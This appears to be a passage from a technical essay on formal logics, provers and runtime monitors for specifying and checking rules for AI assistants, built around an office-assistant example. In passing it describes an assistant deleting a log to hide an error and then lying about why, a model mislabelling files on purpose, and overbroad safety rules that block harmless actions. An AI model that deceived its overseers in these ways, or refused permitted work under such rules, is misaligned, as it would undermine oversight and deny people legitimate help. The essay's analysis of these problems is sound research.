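In the first round the prover fails because it cannot derive *R*. The rule for belief is then applied to the first two premises. Since the assistant believes at *t*₁ that file 17 is a ledger and that every ledger is evidence, it believes at *t*₂ that file 17 is evidence. This adds B(*a*, *t*₂, Evidence(f17)), represented by *R*, to the premises. In the second round the prover derives Forbidden(f17) from *R* and *R* → Forbidden(f17).

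The prover can also derive Forbidden(attachment3), because the name is not inside any operator. It can't derive that the assistant believes attachment 3 is evidence, because a separate letter stands for that whole formula.

The example used a separate rule for file 17. The general rule has a variable inside B:

∀*x* (B(*a*, *t*₂, Evidence(*x*)) → Forbidden(*x*))

If one letter, *T*, replaces the formula that begins with B, the variable disappears. Suppose the premises also include ∀*x* (Ledger(*x*) → B(*a*, *t*₂, Evidence(*x*))) and Ledger(f17). The prover receives:

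1. ∀*x* (Ledger(*x*) → *T*)
2. Ledger(f17)
3. ∀*x* (*T* → Forbidden(*x*))

Lines 1 and 2 give *T*, and line 3 then forbids deleting anything, including the lunch menu. If the specifier had written *y* instead of *x* in one of the premises, the two formulas would have had different letters and the proof would have failed. The definition of shadowing can also be read as replacing the entire general rule with one letter. This reading avoids the false proof but makes the rule useless.

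A better replacement would keep the variable, as in *T*(*x*). The specifier would then need another premise to get from *R*, the belief about the name "f17", to *T*(f17), the belief about the file itself. This step is safe if "f17" is a rigid term. Govindarajulu and colleagues present their algorithm as a sketch and leave the proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. Their released prover may treat variables differently. Anyone who uses the sketch as published should write a separate rule for each file.

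### What no program can decide

A good first-order prover finds a proof if one exists, but may search forever if none does. No program can decide in every case whether a first-order formula follows from given premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this problem and hope to manage it with a library of common proof patterns. They point out that people who verify software routinely deal with the same problem.

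The problem is worse for some conditions, such as F3b in the doctrine of double effect, which requires that one *can't* prove that the agent intends a bad effect. If a prover has found no proof after an hour, there may be none, or the prover may need more time.

First-order logic is decidable if it has only one-place predicates such as Evidence(*x*), but Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding a modal operator makes it undecidable. His method also works for a belief operator B. The formula ¬B ¬(P(*x*) ∧ Q(*y*)) means that the agent does not rule out that *x* is P and *y* is Q. Because this formula relates *x* to *y*, it can serve as a two-place predicate, and first-order logic with a two-place predicate is undecidable.

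Kripke's formula has two free variables inside one operator. In 2001, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev found decidable fragments of several first-order modal logics in which each operator applies only to formulas with at most one free variable. The rest of the language must also be restricted, for example to one-place predicates. The office assistant's clause about belief has this form, since B Evidence(*x*) and F Delete(*x*) each contain only *x*, but the version for every agent doesn't, because Bₓ Evidence(*y*) contains two variables. A specifier can also remove the quantifiers by fixing a finite list of files and agents and replacing "every" with a long "and".

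These results are about what follows from premises. A model checker can always evaluate a formula in a given finite model, so the obstacle is the number of states.

### Is certification impossible?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, claims a much broader limit. According to the paper, no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
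- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal gives two arguments. The first is that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no procedure can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any computer program, Rice's theorem implies that every non-trivial property of their input-output behaviour is undecidable. The second is that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system may behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them.

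The argument about evidence fails if the checking procedure can read the system. In Agarwal's definition, the procedure is given the system itself, but in the proof it can only try inputs. Agarwal's main example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Finitely many inputs may fail to distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, but a procedure that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast for this class of systems.

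If P ≠ NP, the overall conclusion still follows from the argument about computation alone. But it concerns procedures that have to work for every network. A company only has to check its own assistant, and it can build one that is easy to check. Some properties are also easy to check for any network of the kind Agarwal considers. For example, running a feedforward network once shows whether it gives a certain output on a particular input.

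Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A sound and fast method certified 49% of the region but gave no answer for 64% or more. Agarwal takes this to confirm that such methods are incomplete. But the network was right on only 95% of a test grid, so the property may be false somewhere in the square, in which case no sound method could have certified the whole region.

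Both of Agarwal's arguments are about input-output behaviour, which doesn't determine whether an assistant broke the rule about belief. A similar limit still applies, because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever delete a file it has listed as evidence. The program might first run another program and delete the file only if that one stops, and no general procedure can determine which programs stop.

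### Watching a single run

A monitor avoids these limits by checking only the actual run. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for systems that new agents can join, because designers can't predict all the events that such agents will meet. It proposes that the agent monitor itself. The designer specifies which events start a check, what must be true during a certain interval, and what the agent should do if it isn't.

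At any moment, a monitor has observed only a finite part of a run that may continue, and the rule determines whether that part is enough for a verdict.

| Rule | Can a finite part of a run show a breach? | Can it show compliance for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file listed as evidence | yes | no |
| Send the auditor the ledger at some point | no | yes |
| Report every deletion at some point | no | no |
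| Report every deletion within 24 hours | yes | no |

A monitor can never give a final verdict on the third rule while the assistant is running, because the assistant may still report an earlier deletion, or make a new one and not report it. Adding a deadline for reporting lets the monitor detect breaches. A monitor also can't check rules that compare several runs, or apply the causal definition of intention, which depends on what the agent would have done if an outcome had been guaranteed.

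To prevent a breach rather than just report it, a monitor has to check an action before it happens. *Agent-C*, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), therefore allows rules to refer only to the outputs of earlier tool calls. Suppose a company wants to block any deletion that would remove the last copy of a file. If only the delete command reports how many copies are left, that report comes too late, so the agent has to call another tool first to count them.

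### A rule language for tool-using agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a rule language for agents that use a language model to choose their actions. A rule has three main parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change of state or the end of the task.
- The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply.
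- The enforcement is what happens then. The system may stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prescribed action or have the language model reconsider.

In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is asking the user. For the office, the trigger could be deleting a file, and the condition could be that the auditor has asked for it.

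Each condition is a function of the user's request and the agent's trajectory, meaning its states and actions so far. The language has no operators for belief or intention. It can express the condition "the auditor's request appears in an email the assistant has opened", but not what the assistant concluded from that email. If assistants *a* and *b* had the same requests and trajectories, every rule would give the same result for both, even if only *a* believed that file 17 is evidence.

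Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 30 cases of each of 25 kinds of risky instruction. By their category totals, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, the 58 programs did not contain the intended flaw, and the rules flagged none of them. Excluding these, the rules flagged about 91% (333 of 364). The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 that looked harmless run.

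The category closest to the office assistant's rule is "delete sensitive files". The agent refused all 30 instructions in that category and ran no code, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well the rules would catch a deletion.

In a simulated household, the rules stopped the agent from completing hazardous tasks in all ten categories, while its completion rate for safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight driving scenarios, every run complied with the traffic rules. Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a coding task took about 25 seconds. The results are good for known risks, but the researchers wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set.

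OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which caught 87.26% of the risky code in cases the model had not been given and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow. One meant to protect critical configuration files covered only the files and folders mentioned in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

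*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) is a more recent example of work on supervising such agents with rules about time.

### When nothing is labelled "belief"

AJPF can evaluate B Evidence(f17) because a BDI program has a list of beliefs. A language model has numerical weights, the activations they produce as it processes a text, and the text itself, none of which is labelled "belief" or "intention".

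*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for when an internal representation in a large language model may count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representations should tend to match the facts, fit together logically, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

Researchers often look for such a representation with a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. Each criterion rules out a different kind of misleading probe. For the office assistant, a probe that works on sentences about geography may fail on sentences about files, and one that detects information the assistant never uses would not show why the assistant deleted anything. Coherence also matters, but requiring the full closure of KD45 would probably exclude every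 language model, so whoever writes the specification has to decide how much incoherence to tolerate.

Even a good probe would test only which sentences the assistant accepts. It might show that the assistant accepts "attachment 3 is evidence" and rejects "the ledger is evidence", although both names refer to the same file. To apply the rule with "for every *x*", the company would still need a list of suitable names or a conceptual cover.

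According to the paper, language models may have no representation that meets the criteria, in which case attributing beliefs to them would be much less helpful. The rule about belief would then forbid nothing, because its condition would never hold.

Intention raises the same problem. To check the doctrine of double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set what they call a gray box requirement, which is that the checker must be able to establish at any moment what the system intends and doesn't intend, and which actions are not forbidden to it. A planning program with an explicit goal provides the intentions directly. A system's utilities are not enough, because an agent may value an outcome highly without intending it. Most people would like to win a million dollars, but few intend to, since they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider verification impossible if the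 checker can see only a system's inputs and behavior.

Asking the system what it intends relies on its honesty. Under the rule about hiding things from the auditor, for example, an assistant that deletes a log to hide an error has a reason to say it was freeing disk space. An innocent assistant would say the same, so the answer does little to distinguish them. An honest answer can also be wrong, because the process that produces the assistant's explanation may not be the one that produced the deletion. An admission is more useful than a denial, since an assistant has little reason to confess falsely, but it still needs support from other evidence.

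A company can avoid part of the problem by not letting the language model decide about deletions. The model could read the emails and label each file "evidence", "not evidence" or "unsure", while a small BDI program uses the labels to approve or refuse each deletion. For a fixed list of files, AJPF could then check every combination of labels and establish that the program never approves deleting a file labelled "evidence" or "unsure". This works only if the language model has no other way to delete files. The model could still mislabel a file, by mistake or on purpose, but each label is recorded before the deletion, so an auditor can compare it with the emails the model had read.

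## Rules that these logics cannot state

Some rules, such as "assert nothing you believe to be false", are clear in English but cannot be written in the language used so far. Other rules can be written, but the formula leaves open what they forbid. Two people can agree on ∀*x* (Harmful(*x*) → F Do(*x*)) and still disagree about which actions it rules out. A richer language can help with the rule about assertions, but someone still has to decide what "harmful" covers.

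### Assert nothing you believe to be false

The ban on lying in an earlier section covered one statement at a time. If we leave out the addressee and the intention, it is F(C *p* ∧ B ¬*p*), where C *p* means that the assistant asserts *p*. These logics have no variables for statements, so the company needs another formula for *q*, another for *p* ∧ *q*, and so on without end.

The endless list of formulas works as a ban, because anyone can check an assertion against its formula. It fails when the general claim is a condition inside another rule. Suppose the assistant may send its report without review if it has asserted nothing that it believes to be false. Writing one formula per statement gives "if it hasn't asserted *p* while believing *p* false, it may send the report without review", and the same for *q*. An assistant that lied about *p* but not about *q* meets the condition for *q*,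 so it may send the report without review.

The extension that solves this is a propositional quantifier, which binds a variable standing in the place of a statement. Fritz, in *Propositional Quantifiers*, uses ∀*p* (B *p* → *p*) for "everything the agent believes is true". The two rules become:

- ∀*p* F(C *p* ∧ B ¬*p*)
- (∀*p* ¬(C *p* ∧ B ¬*p*)) → ¬F Send(report)

In many logics, quantifiers over propositions add no expressive power. If only the truth value of *p* matters, ∀*p* φ is equivalent to the conjunction of two cases, one with a logical truth ⊤ in place of *p* and one with a contradiction ⊥. The ban can't be reduced this way, because an agent's beliefs don't depend only on what is true. The reduction would give F(C ⊤ ∧ B ¬⊤) ∧ F(C ⊥ ∧ B ¬⊥), which doesn't cover an ordinary lie about the shared folder.

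In a Kripke model, a propositional variable ranges over sets of worlds, so statements that are true in the same worlds count as the same statement. Suppose the assistant adds up a column wrongly and reports 412 instead of 417. A false sum is false in every world, so the assistant has in effect asserted ⊥. By necessitation it also believes ¬⊥, so its honest mistake breaks the ban. This is another case of logical omniscience, and a rule about all assertions can't avoid it by being limited to simple statements about files. A quantifier over sentences would avoid it, but needs a belief predicate, which brings the risk of paradox described earlier. Fritz points out that it also needs a truth predicate and a way to form a name for each statement.

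The other drawback is that adding propositional quantifiers often produces a logic that no set of axioms can capture, as Fritz reports. *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification* does provide complete axioms for a single KD45 believer. But Aldo Antonelli and Richmond Thomason showed in 2002 that with two agents whose knowledge obeys S5, the logic is as strong as full second-order logic, which has no complete proof system. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of newer logics of knowledge, traces this line of work back to Kit Fine's 1970 paper.

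### Evidence as things actually stand

Suppose the assistant must not take any step that leaves open a future in which every file that is evidence *now* is gone. With ◇ for "in at least one future that is still open", there are two obvious ways to write the condition:

- ∀*x* (Evidence(*x*) → ◇ Gone(*x*)) means that each file that is evidence now is gone in some open future, but it may be a different future for each file.
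- ◇ ∀*x* (Evidence(*x*) → Gone(*x*)) means that there is a future in which every file that is evidence *then* is gone. This is trivially true if the inquiry may close, so that nothing counts as evidence any more.

To express the rule, the quantifier must be inside ◇, but the word "evidence" must be evaluated outside it. An actuality operator, @, makes this possible. The formula @φ is true in any world if φ is true in the actual world. The condition can then be written as ◇ ∀*x* (@Evidence(*x*) → Gone(*x*)). John Crossley and Lloyd Humberstone published a pioneering logic of actuality in 1977.

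Kocurek, in *On the Expressive Power of First-Order Modal Logic with Two-Dimensional Operators*, complains that writers on this subject often claim that a sentence has no formula just because the obvious attempts fail. His own proofs use a game between two players, Abelard and Eloïse. A simplified version of his models shows that the condition about evidence can't be expressed without @. It uses two offices with infinitely many files. Infinitely many of the files are evidence now, infinitely many are not, and none are gone yet. In every future, nothing counts as evidence any more, and the files that were never evidence are still there. No arrows lead from a future back to the present.

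- In office 1, for every finite, non-empty set of evidence files, there is a future where those files survive and all the other evidence is gone.
- Office 2 has the same futures and one more, in which all the evidence is gone.

The condition is true in office 2 and false in office 1. In the game, Abelard picks a file in either office, or moves from the present to a future, and Eloïse has to reply in the other office. She loses if, at any point, a simple statement is true of the files picked in one office but false of their counterparts in the other.

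1. In the present, Eloïse answers an evidence file with an evidence file and any other file with another such file. She never runs out of either.
2. If Abelard moves to a future where some evidence survives, she moves to one where the counterparts of the picked survivors survive and the counterparts of the picked files that are gone are gone too.
3. If Abelard moves in office 2 to the future without any evidence, she moves in office 1 to a future where the only surviving evidence consists of files that nobody has picked. There is always one, because the players have picked only finitely many files.
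4. In any future, both offices have infinitely many files that are gone and infinitely many that survive, so she can keep matching Abelard's picks.

Eloïse never loses the game without @, so every formula without @ has the same truth value in both offices. If the language includes @, Abelard wins. After step 3, he picks a surviving evidence file in office 1. Eloïse has to answer with a surviving file in office 2, and none of those was evidence, so @Evidence is true of his file and false of hers.

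Each pick made in the present lets a formula refer to one file at later times, and a formula can contain only finitely many picks. The assignment operator [*x* := *t*] has the same limit. In an office with a fixed list of 500 files, the specifier could avoid @ by writing a separate clause for each set of files that might be the evidence, but this would take 2⁵⁰⁰ clauses.

In 1976 Allen Hazen sketched a proof that, without an operator like @, no formula expresses "There could have been things other than there actually are". The proof needs two models to be equivalent, but the second adds a new individual that exists only in worlds that also contain old ones. Kocurek noticed that a formula can therefore distinguish the models, so they are not equivalent. Adding a world that contains only the new individual repairs the proof.

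Kocurek proves that the actuality operator @ is not enough if the quantifiers range only over what exists in each world. Suppose the company is worried about leaks instead of losses, and the condition is that every currently confidential file becomes public. If half of these files leak and the other half cease to exist, a quantifier inside ◇ ignores the files that no longer exist, so the formula ◇ ∀*x* (@Confidential(*x*) → Public(*x*)) is true even though the condition is not met. To avoid this, the quantifiers need a fixed domain that includes every possible file.

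The operator also leads back to only one world. Suppose that at every moment there must be an open future in which every file missing *at that moment* is back. Inside that rule @ refers to the start of the run, which is too early. Kocurek proves that @ and a fixed domain can't express a sentence of the same form, "Necessarily, everyone who's rich could have been poor". The remedy is a further operator, ↓, that resets which world counts as actual:

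□ ↓ ◇ ∀*x* (@Missing(*x*) → Back(*x*))

Inside a belief, @ gives strange results. Assistant *a* from the first section believes that file 17 is evidence, although in w1, the actual world, it is a price list. B @*e* is true in w1 if @*e* is true in w2 and w3. But @*e* is always evaluated at w1, where *e* is false, so B @*e* is false and B ¬@*e* is true. The formulas therefore give the mistaken assistant a correct belief, that file 17 is not actually evidence. A specifier should use @ to compare a possible future with the facts, but not in formulas for what the assistant believes the facts are. Two-dimensional semantics evaluates each formula at a pair of worlds, so that the world counted as actual can shift too. Lampert (2017), in *Actuality and The A Priori*, proves that a language of this type still can't represent one natural-language sentence, and argues that the most natural repairs defeat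 the language's original philosophical purpose.

*Modal model theory* (2020) shows that adding the @ operator to a modal logic whose worlds are graphs lets the language interpret all of set-theoretic truth. No program could therefore decide which of the language's sentences are true.

### Two assistants, one imagined intruder

Assistant *a* believes that an intruder changed the permissions on the shared folder. Assistant *b* believes that the same intruder took the ledger. But there is no intruder. A software update changed the permissions, and a colleague moved the ledger. To avoid duplicated work, the company has a rule that an assistant must not start hunting for an intruder that another assistant is already hunting.

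The philosopher Peter Geach raised this problem in 1967 with a sentence about two villagers: Hob thinks a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she (the same witch) killed Cob's sow. The sentence seems able to be true even if there are no witches. For the assistants, the candidates are:

- ∃*x* (Bₐ Changed(*x*) ∧ B_b Took(*x*)). This requires a real intruder.
- Bₐ ∃*x* Changed(*x*) ∧ B_b ∃*x* Took(*x*). This allows the assistants to be hunting different intruders.
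- Bₐ ∃*x* (Changed(*x*) ∧ B_b Took(*x*)). This requires *a* to have a belief about what *b* believes, and *a* may never have heard of *b*.

The argument that no formula can express Geach's sentence is weaker than the corresponding argument about actuality. A proof by Kocurek's method requires an exact truth condition for the English sentence, and philosophers don't agree on one for Geach's.

One extension lets the quantifier range over intruders that might have existed. The first formula can then be true without a real intruder, but countless possible intruders fit what each assistant believes. Whoever builds the model has to decide that the same possible intruder appears in the worlds compatible with *a*'s beliefs and in those compatible with *b*'s, and nothing about either assistant determines that choice.

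The rule could instead use individual concepts, which pick out an individual in each world. It would apply if some concept picks out whoever changed the permissions in *a*'s belief worlds and whoever took the ledger in *b*'s. But if the two assistants disagree about anything, no world is compatible with the beliefs of both, so we can always build such a concept by combining *a*'s intruder in *a*'s worlds with *b*'s intruder in *b*'s. Any two assistants that each believe in some intruder would then count as hunting the same one. The company therefore has to restrict the concepts, for example to those that derive from a common source.

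The company could number each security alert and forbid a second hunt based on the same alert. That rule is easy to state because the alerts exist, even if the intruder does not. But it would allow two assistants to hunt the same imagined intruder if they started from different alerts, and it would forbid a second hunt when two assistants started from the same alert but suspected different people.

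### Knowledge of someone and knowledge under a name

The formulas in earlier sections used variables to separate *de re* from *de dicto* attitudes. A specifier might hope for a simpler language with no variables and only one operator for knowledge under a name. *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* proves that this would lose something. In an egocentric logic, a formula is true or false of an agent in a world, so *p* might mean "has access to the ledger". The paper has three operators for each name *n* (it writes the last one as @, though it isn't the actuality operator):

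- Rₙ *p*: the agent knows, of the agent that *n* actually names, that this agent is *p*.
- Dₙ *p*: the agent knows that whoever *n* names is *p*.
- Atₙ *p*: the agent that *n* names in the current world is *p*.

D is definable from R and At, because Dₙ φ is equivalent to Rₘ Atₙ φ for any name *m*. Atₙ φ has the same truth value for every agent, so it doesn't matter whom *m* names. But R is not definable from D and At. The proof uses two assistants, *a* and *b*, and the name "duty assistant", which refers to *a* in world *w* and to *b* in world *u*. In each world, only the duty assistant has access to the ledger. Only *b* can tell the two worlds apart.

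| Formula (*n* is "duty assistant") | *a* in *w* | *b* in *w* | *a* in *u* | *b* in *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | true | false | false | true |
| ¬*p* | false | true | true | false |
| Dₙ *p* | true | true | true | true |
| Rₙ *p* | false | true | false | true |

Every formula built from *p* with "not", "or", D and At has the pattern of *p*, the pattern of ¬*p*, or the same truth value in all four columns. Applying any of these operations to formulas with these patterns gives a formula that also has one of them. The row for Rₙ *p* has a different pattern, so no formula built this way is equivalent to it. The paper uses a different model to show that R alone can't define D.

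This matters for a rule such as "send the ledger only to an assistant that you know has access". In the table, both assistants know that the duty assistant has access. Only *b* knows of a particular assistant that it has access, so *b* can choose the right address. A language with D and At can't express the difference between these two kinds of knowledge.

The proof assumes that each name refers to exactly one agent in each world, so it doesn't cover a name for the imagined intruder. If a name had several bearers, each operator would split into "knows about all of them" and "knows about some of them". The paper also assumes that worlds an agent can't tell apart form groups, as in S5. The result still extends to belief, because every S5 model also meets the conditions for KD45. The same model therefore shows that *de re* belief isn't definable from *de dicto* belief.

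The result depends more on the lack of variables. Wang and Seligman's language has variables and expresses both forms with the assignment operator. If a name's reference also depends on who uses it, as with "my best friend", Dₙ φ and Rₘ Atₙ φ are no longer equivalent. Adding the name "self" restores the equivalence, with R_self Atₙ φ in place of Rₘ Atₙ φ.

### Reveal nothing about the secret

Suppose the auditor may or may not have flagged file 17, and the assistant must reveal nothing about this to a visitor. The visitor asks the assistant to delete the file. Two assistants might respond as follows:

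| Assistant | If the auditor has flagged the file | If the auditor hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | refuses | refuses |
| Selective | refuses | deletes it |

If the auditor has flagged the file, both assistants refuse and the two runs are identical, but only the selective assistant's refusal reveals the secret. The rule therefore can't be a condition on a single run. Under the definition used so far, each run either meets a specification or breaks it, so this rule isn't a specification. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for conditions on a whole set of runs.

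A logic can quantify over runs directly, as HyperLTL does. The rule then means that in any two runs where the visitor makes the same requests, the visitor gets the same answers, whether or not the auditor has flagged the file. A checker then has to consider pairs of runs instead of single ones, and the computation required grows steeply for rules that alternate "for every run" with "there is a run".

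A knowledge operator can do some of this without new quantifiers, because its arrows already connect different runs. Let K mean "the visitor knows that", with an arrow between two runs if they look the same to the visitor, and let *g* mean that the auditor has flagged the file. The rule becomes ¬K *g* ∧ ¬K ¬*g*, which says that the visitor does not know whether the file has been flagged. The uniform assistant satisfies this rule because a refusal leaves both possibilities open, while the selective assistant breaks it in every run. But the model has to contain every run of the assistant's program, and the analysis assumes that the visitor knows the program.

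Under the formula, the assistant is also at fault if the visitor already knew the secret. A fairer rule requires that the visitor can't rule out anything after the conversation that they couldn't rule out before it. If the secret is a four-digit code and the visitor starts with no information about it, all 10,000 codes must still be possible as far as they know, since ruling out even one would mean they had learned something.

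A knowledge operator can't express a change in probability. Suppose a rule forbids the assistant from letting the visitor know whether the auditor has flagged the file, and the assistant refuses 99% of the time if the auditor has flagged it and 1% of the time otherwise. After a refusal, the visitor can't exclude either possibility, so the assistant has complied. But if the two possibilities were equally likely at first, the probability that the auditor has flagged the file is now 99%.

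### "Most" and "probably"

The company may allow some losses, as in "do not delete most of the drafts". The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ can't express "most", meaning more than half. Kocurek's game gives a proof. Suppose one folder has *n* deleted drafts and *n* surviving ones, and a second has *n* + 1 deleted and *n* surviving. Most of the drafts are deleted only in the second folder. A formula with *n* nested quantifiers corresponds to *n* picks. Each group in each folder has at least *n* drafts, so Eloïse can always answer a new pick with an unpicked draft from the matching group. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both folders. This holds for every *n*, so no formula of any length can express "most".

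Adding a quantifier M*x* for "most things *x*" isn't enough to state "most drafts are kept". Suppose the office has 1,000 files, of which 10 are drafts, and the assistant has deleted all 10. Then M*x* (Draft(*x*) → Kept(*x*)) is still true, because the other 990 files aren't drafts and so satisfy the conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* describes the remedy, a binary quantifier Q(A, B) that takes two predicates, here "draft" and "kept". Fritz's *Modal Ontology and Generalized Quantifiers* studies modal logics with quantifiers of this broader type.

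Even with a binary quantifier for "most", the specifier must choose whether to put it inside or outside the belief operator B, as with "some". The specifier must also decide what counts as one file. If the variables range over names, a file called both "ledger" and "attachment 3" counts as two, and an assistant could satisfy a rule to keep most files by keeping one file with many names.

These logics also cannot state rules that depend on how probable an agent considers something. Suppose an assistant must not delete a file that it considers more likely than not to be evidence. Two assistants may have identical arrows, one to a world where file 17 is evidence and one to a world where it isn't. The first assistant gives a probability of 90% to the world where the file is evidence, and the second gives it 10%. Every formula with B has the same truth value for both assistants, so no such formula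 can forbid the deletion only for the first.

The extension gives each world a weight and adds formulas such as Pr(*e*) > 0.5. But if believing something means giving it a high enough probability, axiom K fails. Suppose exactly one of 100 files is evidence, each file has a 1% chance of being it, and the assistant may delete a file if it is at least 95% sure that the file isn't evidence. It may then delete all 100 files, although it is certain that one of them is evidence. The company can prevent this by limiting the probability that the deleted files include the evidence. With a limit of 5%, the assistant may delete five files.

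### Words that leave cases open

The clause about belief uses the predicate Evidence, and the truth conditions for B and F give an exact verdict once the model specifies which files are evidence in which worlds. The logic doesn't determine which files those are. One lawyer may count as evidence only what the auditor has asked for, while another may include anything relevant to an inquiry that could still begin. An email containing a joke about the ledger is then evidence only for the second lawyer. Both lawyers can accept the same formula, but they will disagree about whether the assistant may delete the email.

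Adding more logical notation does not remove this disagreement. The definition "*x* is evidence if and only if *x* is relevant to an inquiry" replaces one open word, "evidence", with another, "relevant". The company can use a more precise condition, such as "the auditor has asked for *x*", which makes the verdicts definite but changes the rule. It could also keep the open word and require the assistant to refer doubtful cases to a named person, which would cause delays.

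A cautious company can keep several readings at once. If Evidence₁ and Evidence₂ are the two lawyers' predicates, it can forbid the deletion of any file that the assistant believes to be evidence in at least one sense:

∀*x* ((File(*x*) ∧ (B Evidence₁(*x*) ∨ B Evidence₂(*x*))) → F Delete(*x*))

This protects the email, but it covers only readings that someone has thought of. A very broad reading would protect every file in the office.

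A predicate inside B may also express either the company's concept or the assistant's. Suppose the company uses the second lawyer's reading of "evidence" and the assistant uses the first's. The assistant believes that the email is relevant to a likely inquiry, but also that it "isn't evidence". If Evidence has the company's meaning, B Evidence(email) is true, but a checker that looks for the assistant's own label "evidence" won't find it applied to the email and will pass the deletion. The specifier therefore has to state separately which of the assistant's internal labels correspond to the predicate, because the formula doesn't include this.

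### When a concept changes

Words in a rule can also become ambiguous after the rule is written. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of a system trained to value "transparency", understood as giving clear explanations. Later the system becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. The original rule doesn't determine whether explanations must be clear or faithful. "Consent" can become ambiguous in the same way if users explicitly approve an action only because the system has cultivated their trust.

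Suppose the office's storage system starts to rebuild files on demand from fragments shared between files. "Delete the ledger" could now mean removing the ledger's entry from the index or destroying its fragments. The company never chose between these because previously nobody could do one without the other. It has to choose now, and the facts about the old rule may not settle the choice.

The assistant's concepts can also change, even though the company's rule may still be clear. After an update, the assistant might apply its label "evidence" only to signed documents. It would then delete unsigned drafts that it used to protect, and every check that relies on the label would still pass. The company can catch some of these changes by keeping a set of files with agreed labels and testing the assistant on them after each update, but this test can't show how the assistant treats new types of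 file that aren't in the set.

Spizzirri draws a much stronger conclusion, that any static encoding of values will misfit the contexts that an AI system's own operation creates, and that continual updating won't solve this because the updated values will misfit in turn. The examples show that this can happen, and that more data in the old vocabulary may not reveal it, but not that it must happen to every rule. A ban on sending a delete command to any of 20 listed storage addresses is unlikely to split as "transparency" did, though it could become irrelevant if the ledger moves. Updating also looks more promising for a narrow rule, since the company only needs to notice a split before it causes an irreversible loss.

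### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can completely capture harm, if what counts as harm is external to the specification. The argument uses information theory. The entropy of the true classification is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which cases are harmful. The mutual information is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's central theorem is that for any specification with an external ground truth, the mutual information is strictly less than the entropy. The proof sketch has two steps:

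1. The ground truth is external to the specification, so it contains information that is not in the specification.
2. Perfect capture would require the mutual information to equal the entropy, so that the specification fully determines the ground truth.

Since these contradict each other, Young concludes that perfect capture is impossible. The second step is correct, so the argument depends on the first, which can mean two things. If "external" means only that something other than the specification determines what is harmful, the step doesn't follow. Suppose that harm in an office means deleting a file on the auditor's list. There are two files, each with an independent 50% chance of being on the list, so the entropy is 2 bits. The auditor alone decides what goes on the list, and the company copies the finished list into its specification. The specification then removes both bits of uncertainty,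 although the ground truth is still external.

If "external" instead means that the ground truth contains information missing from the specification, the first step is true by definition. But then the premise is the same as the conclusion, because the amount of missing information is exactly the entropy minus the mutual information. The theorem also fails in the trivial case where nothing in the office could be harmful, because the entropy is then zero and mutual information can't be less than zero.

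Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about its territory, but a specification of harm only has to sort cases into harmful and harmless. Young also observes that the same act, such as chemotherapy, can be harmful in one context and beneficial in another, but a rule can mention the context.

Another argument is based on people using the word "harm" in different ways. Young measures this variation with a "semantic entropy" over the possible meanings, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment if this entropy is above zero. The supporting argument is that positive semantic entropy means the ground truth also has positive entropy, and that the specification must therefore fall short. The office with two files is a counterexample to the last step, since its entropy is 2 bits and nothing is missing. Young suggests testing the framework by measuring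 how much people disagree about 1,000 medical cases. If the disagreement were 0.8 bits and a system captured 0.4, the gap would show that this system falls short, but not that every system must.

The remaining claim is about particular words, and someone has to establish it for each word. In Young's example, a medical system told to "minimise harm" has to choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. The instruction doesn't determine whether to minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one person. A hospital can make its rule definite on this point by choosing one of the two. Some people will still think the hospital chose wrongly, and formalising the rule can't resolve that disagreement.

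No specification can capture the answer to a case that nobody has settled, by choice or by agreement, because there is no answer yet. Young advises that systems act cautiously when they are uncertain what counts as harm. That advice is sound even without the theorem, and the company already follows it if it forbids the assistant to delete any file not yet ruled out as evidence.
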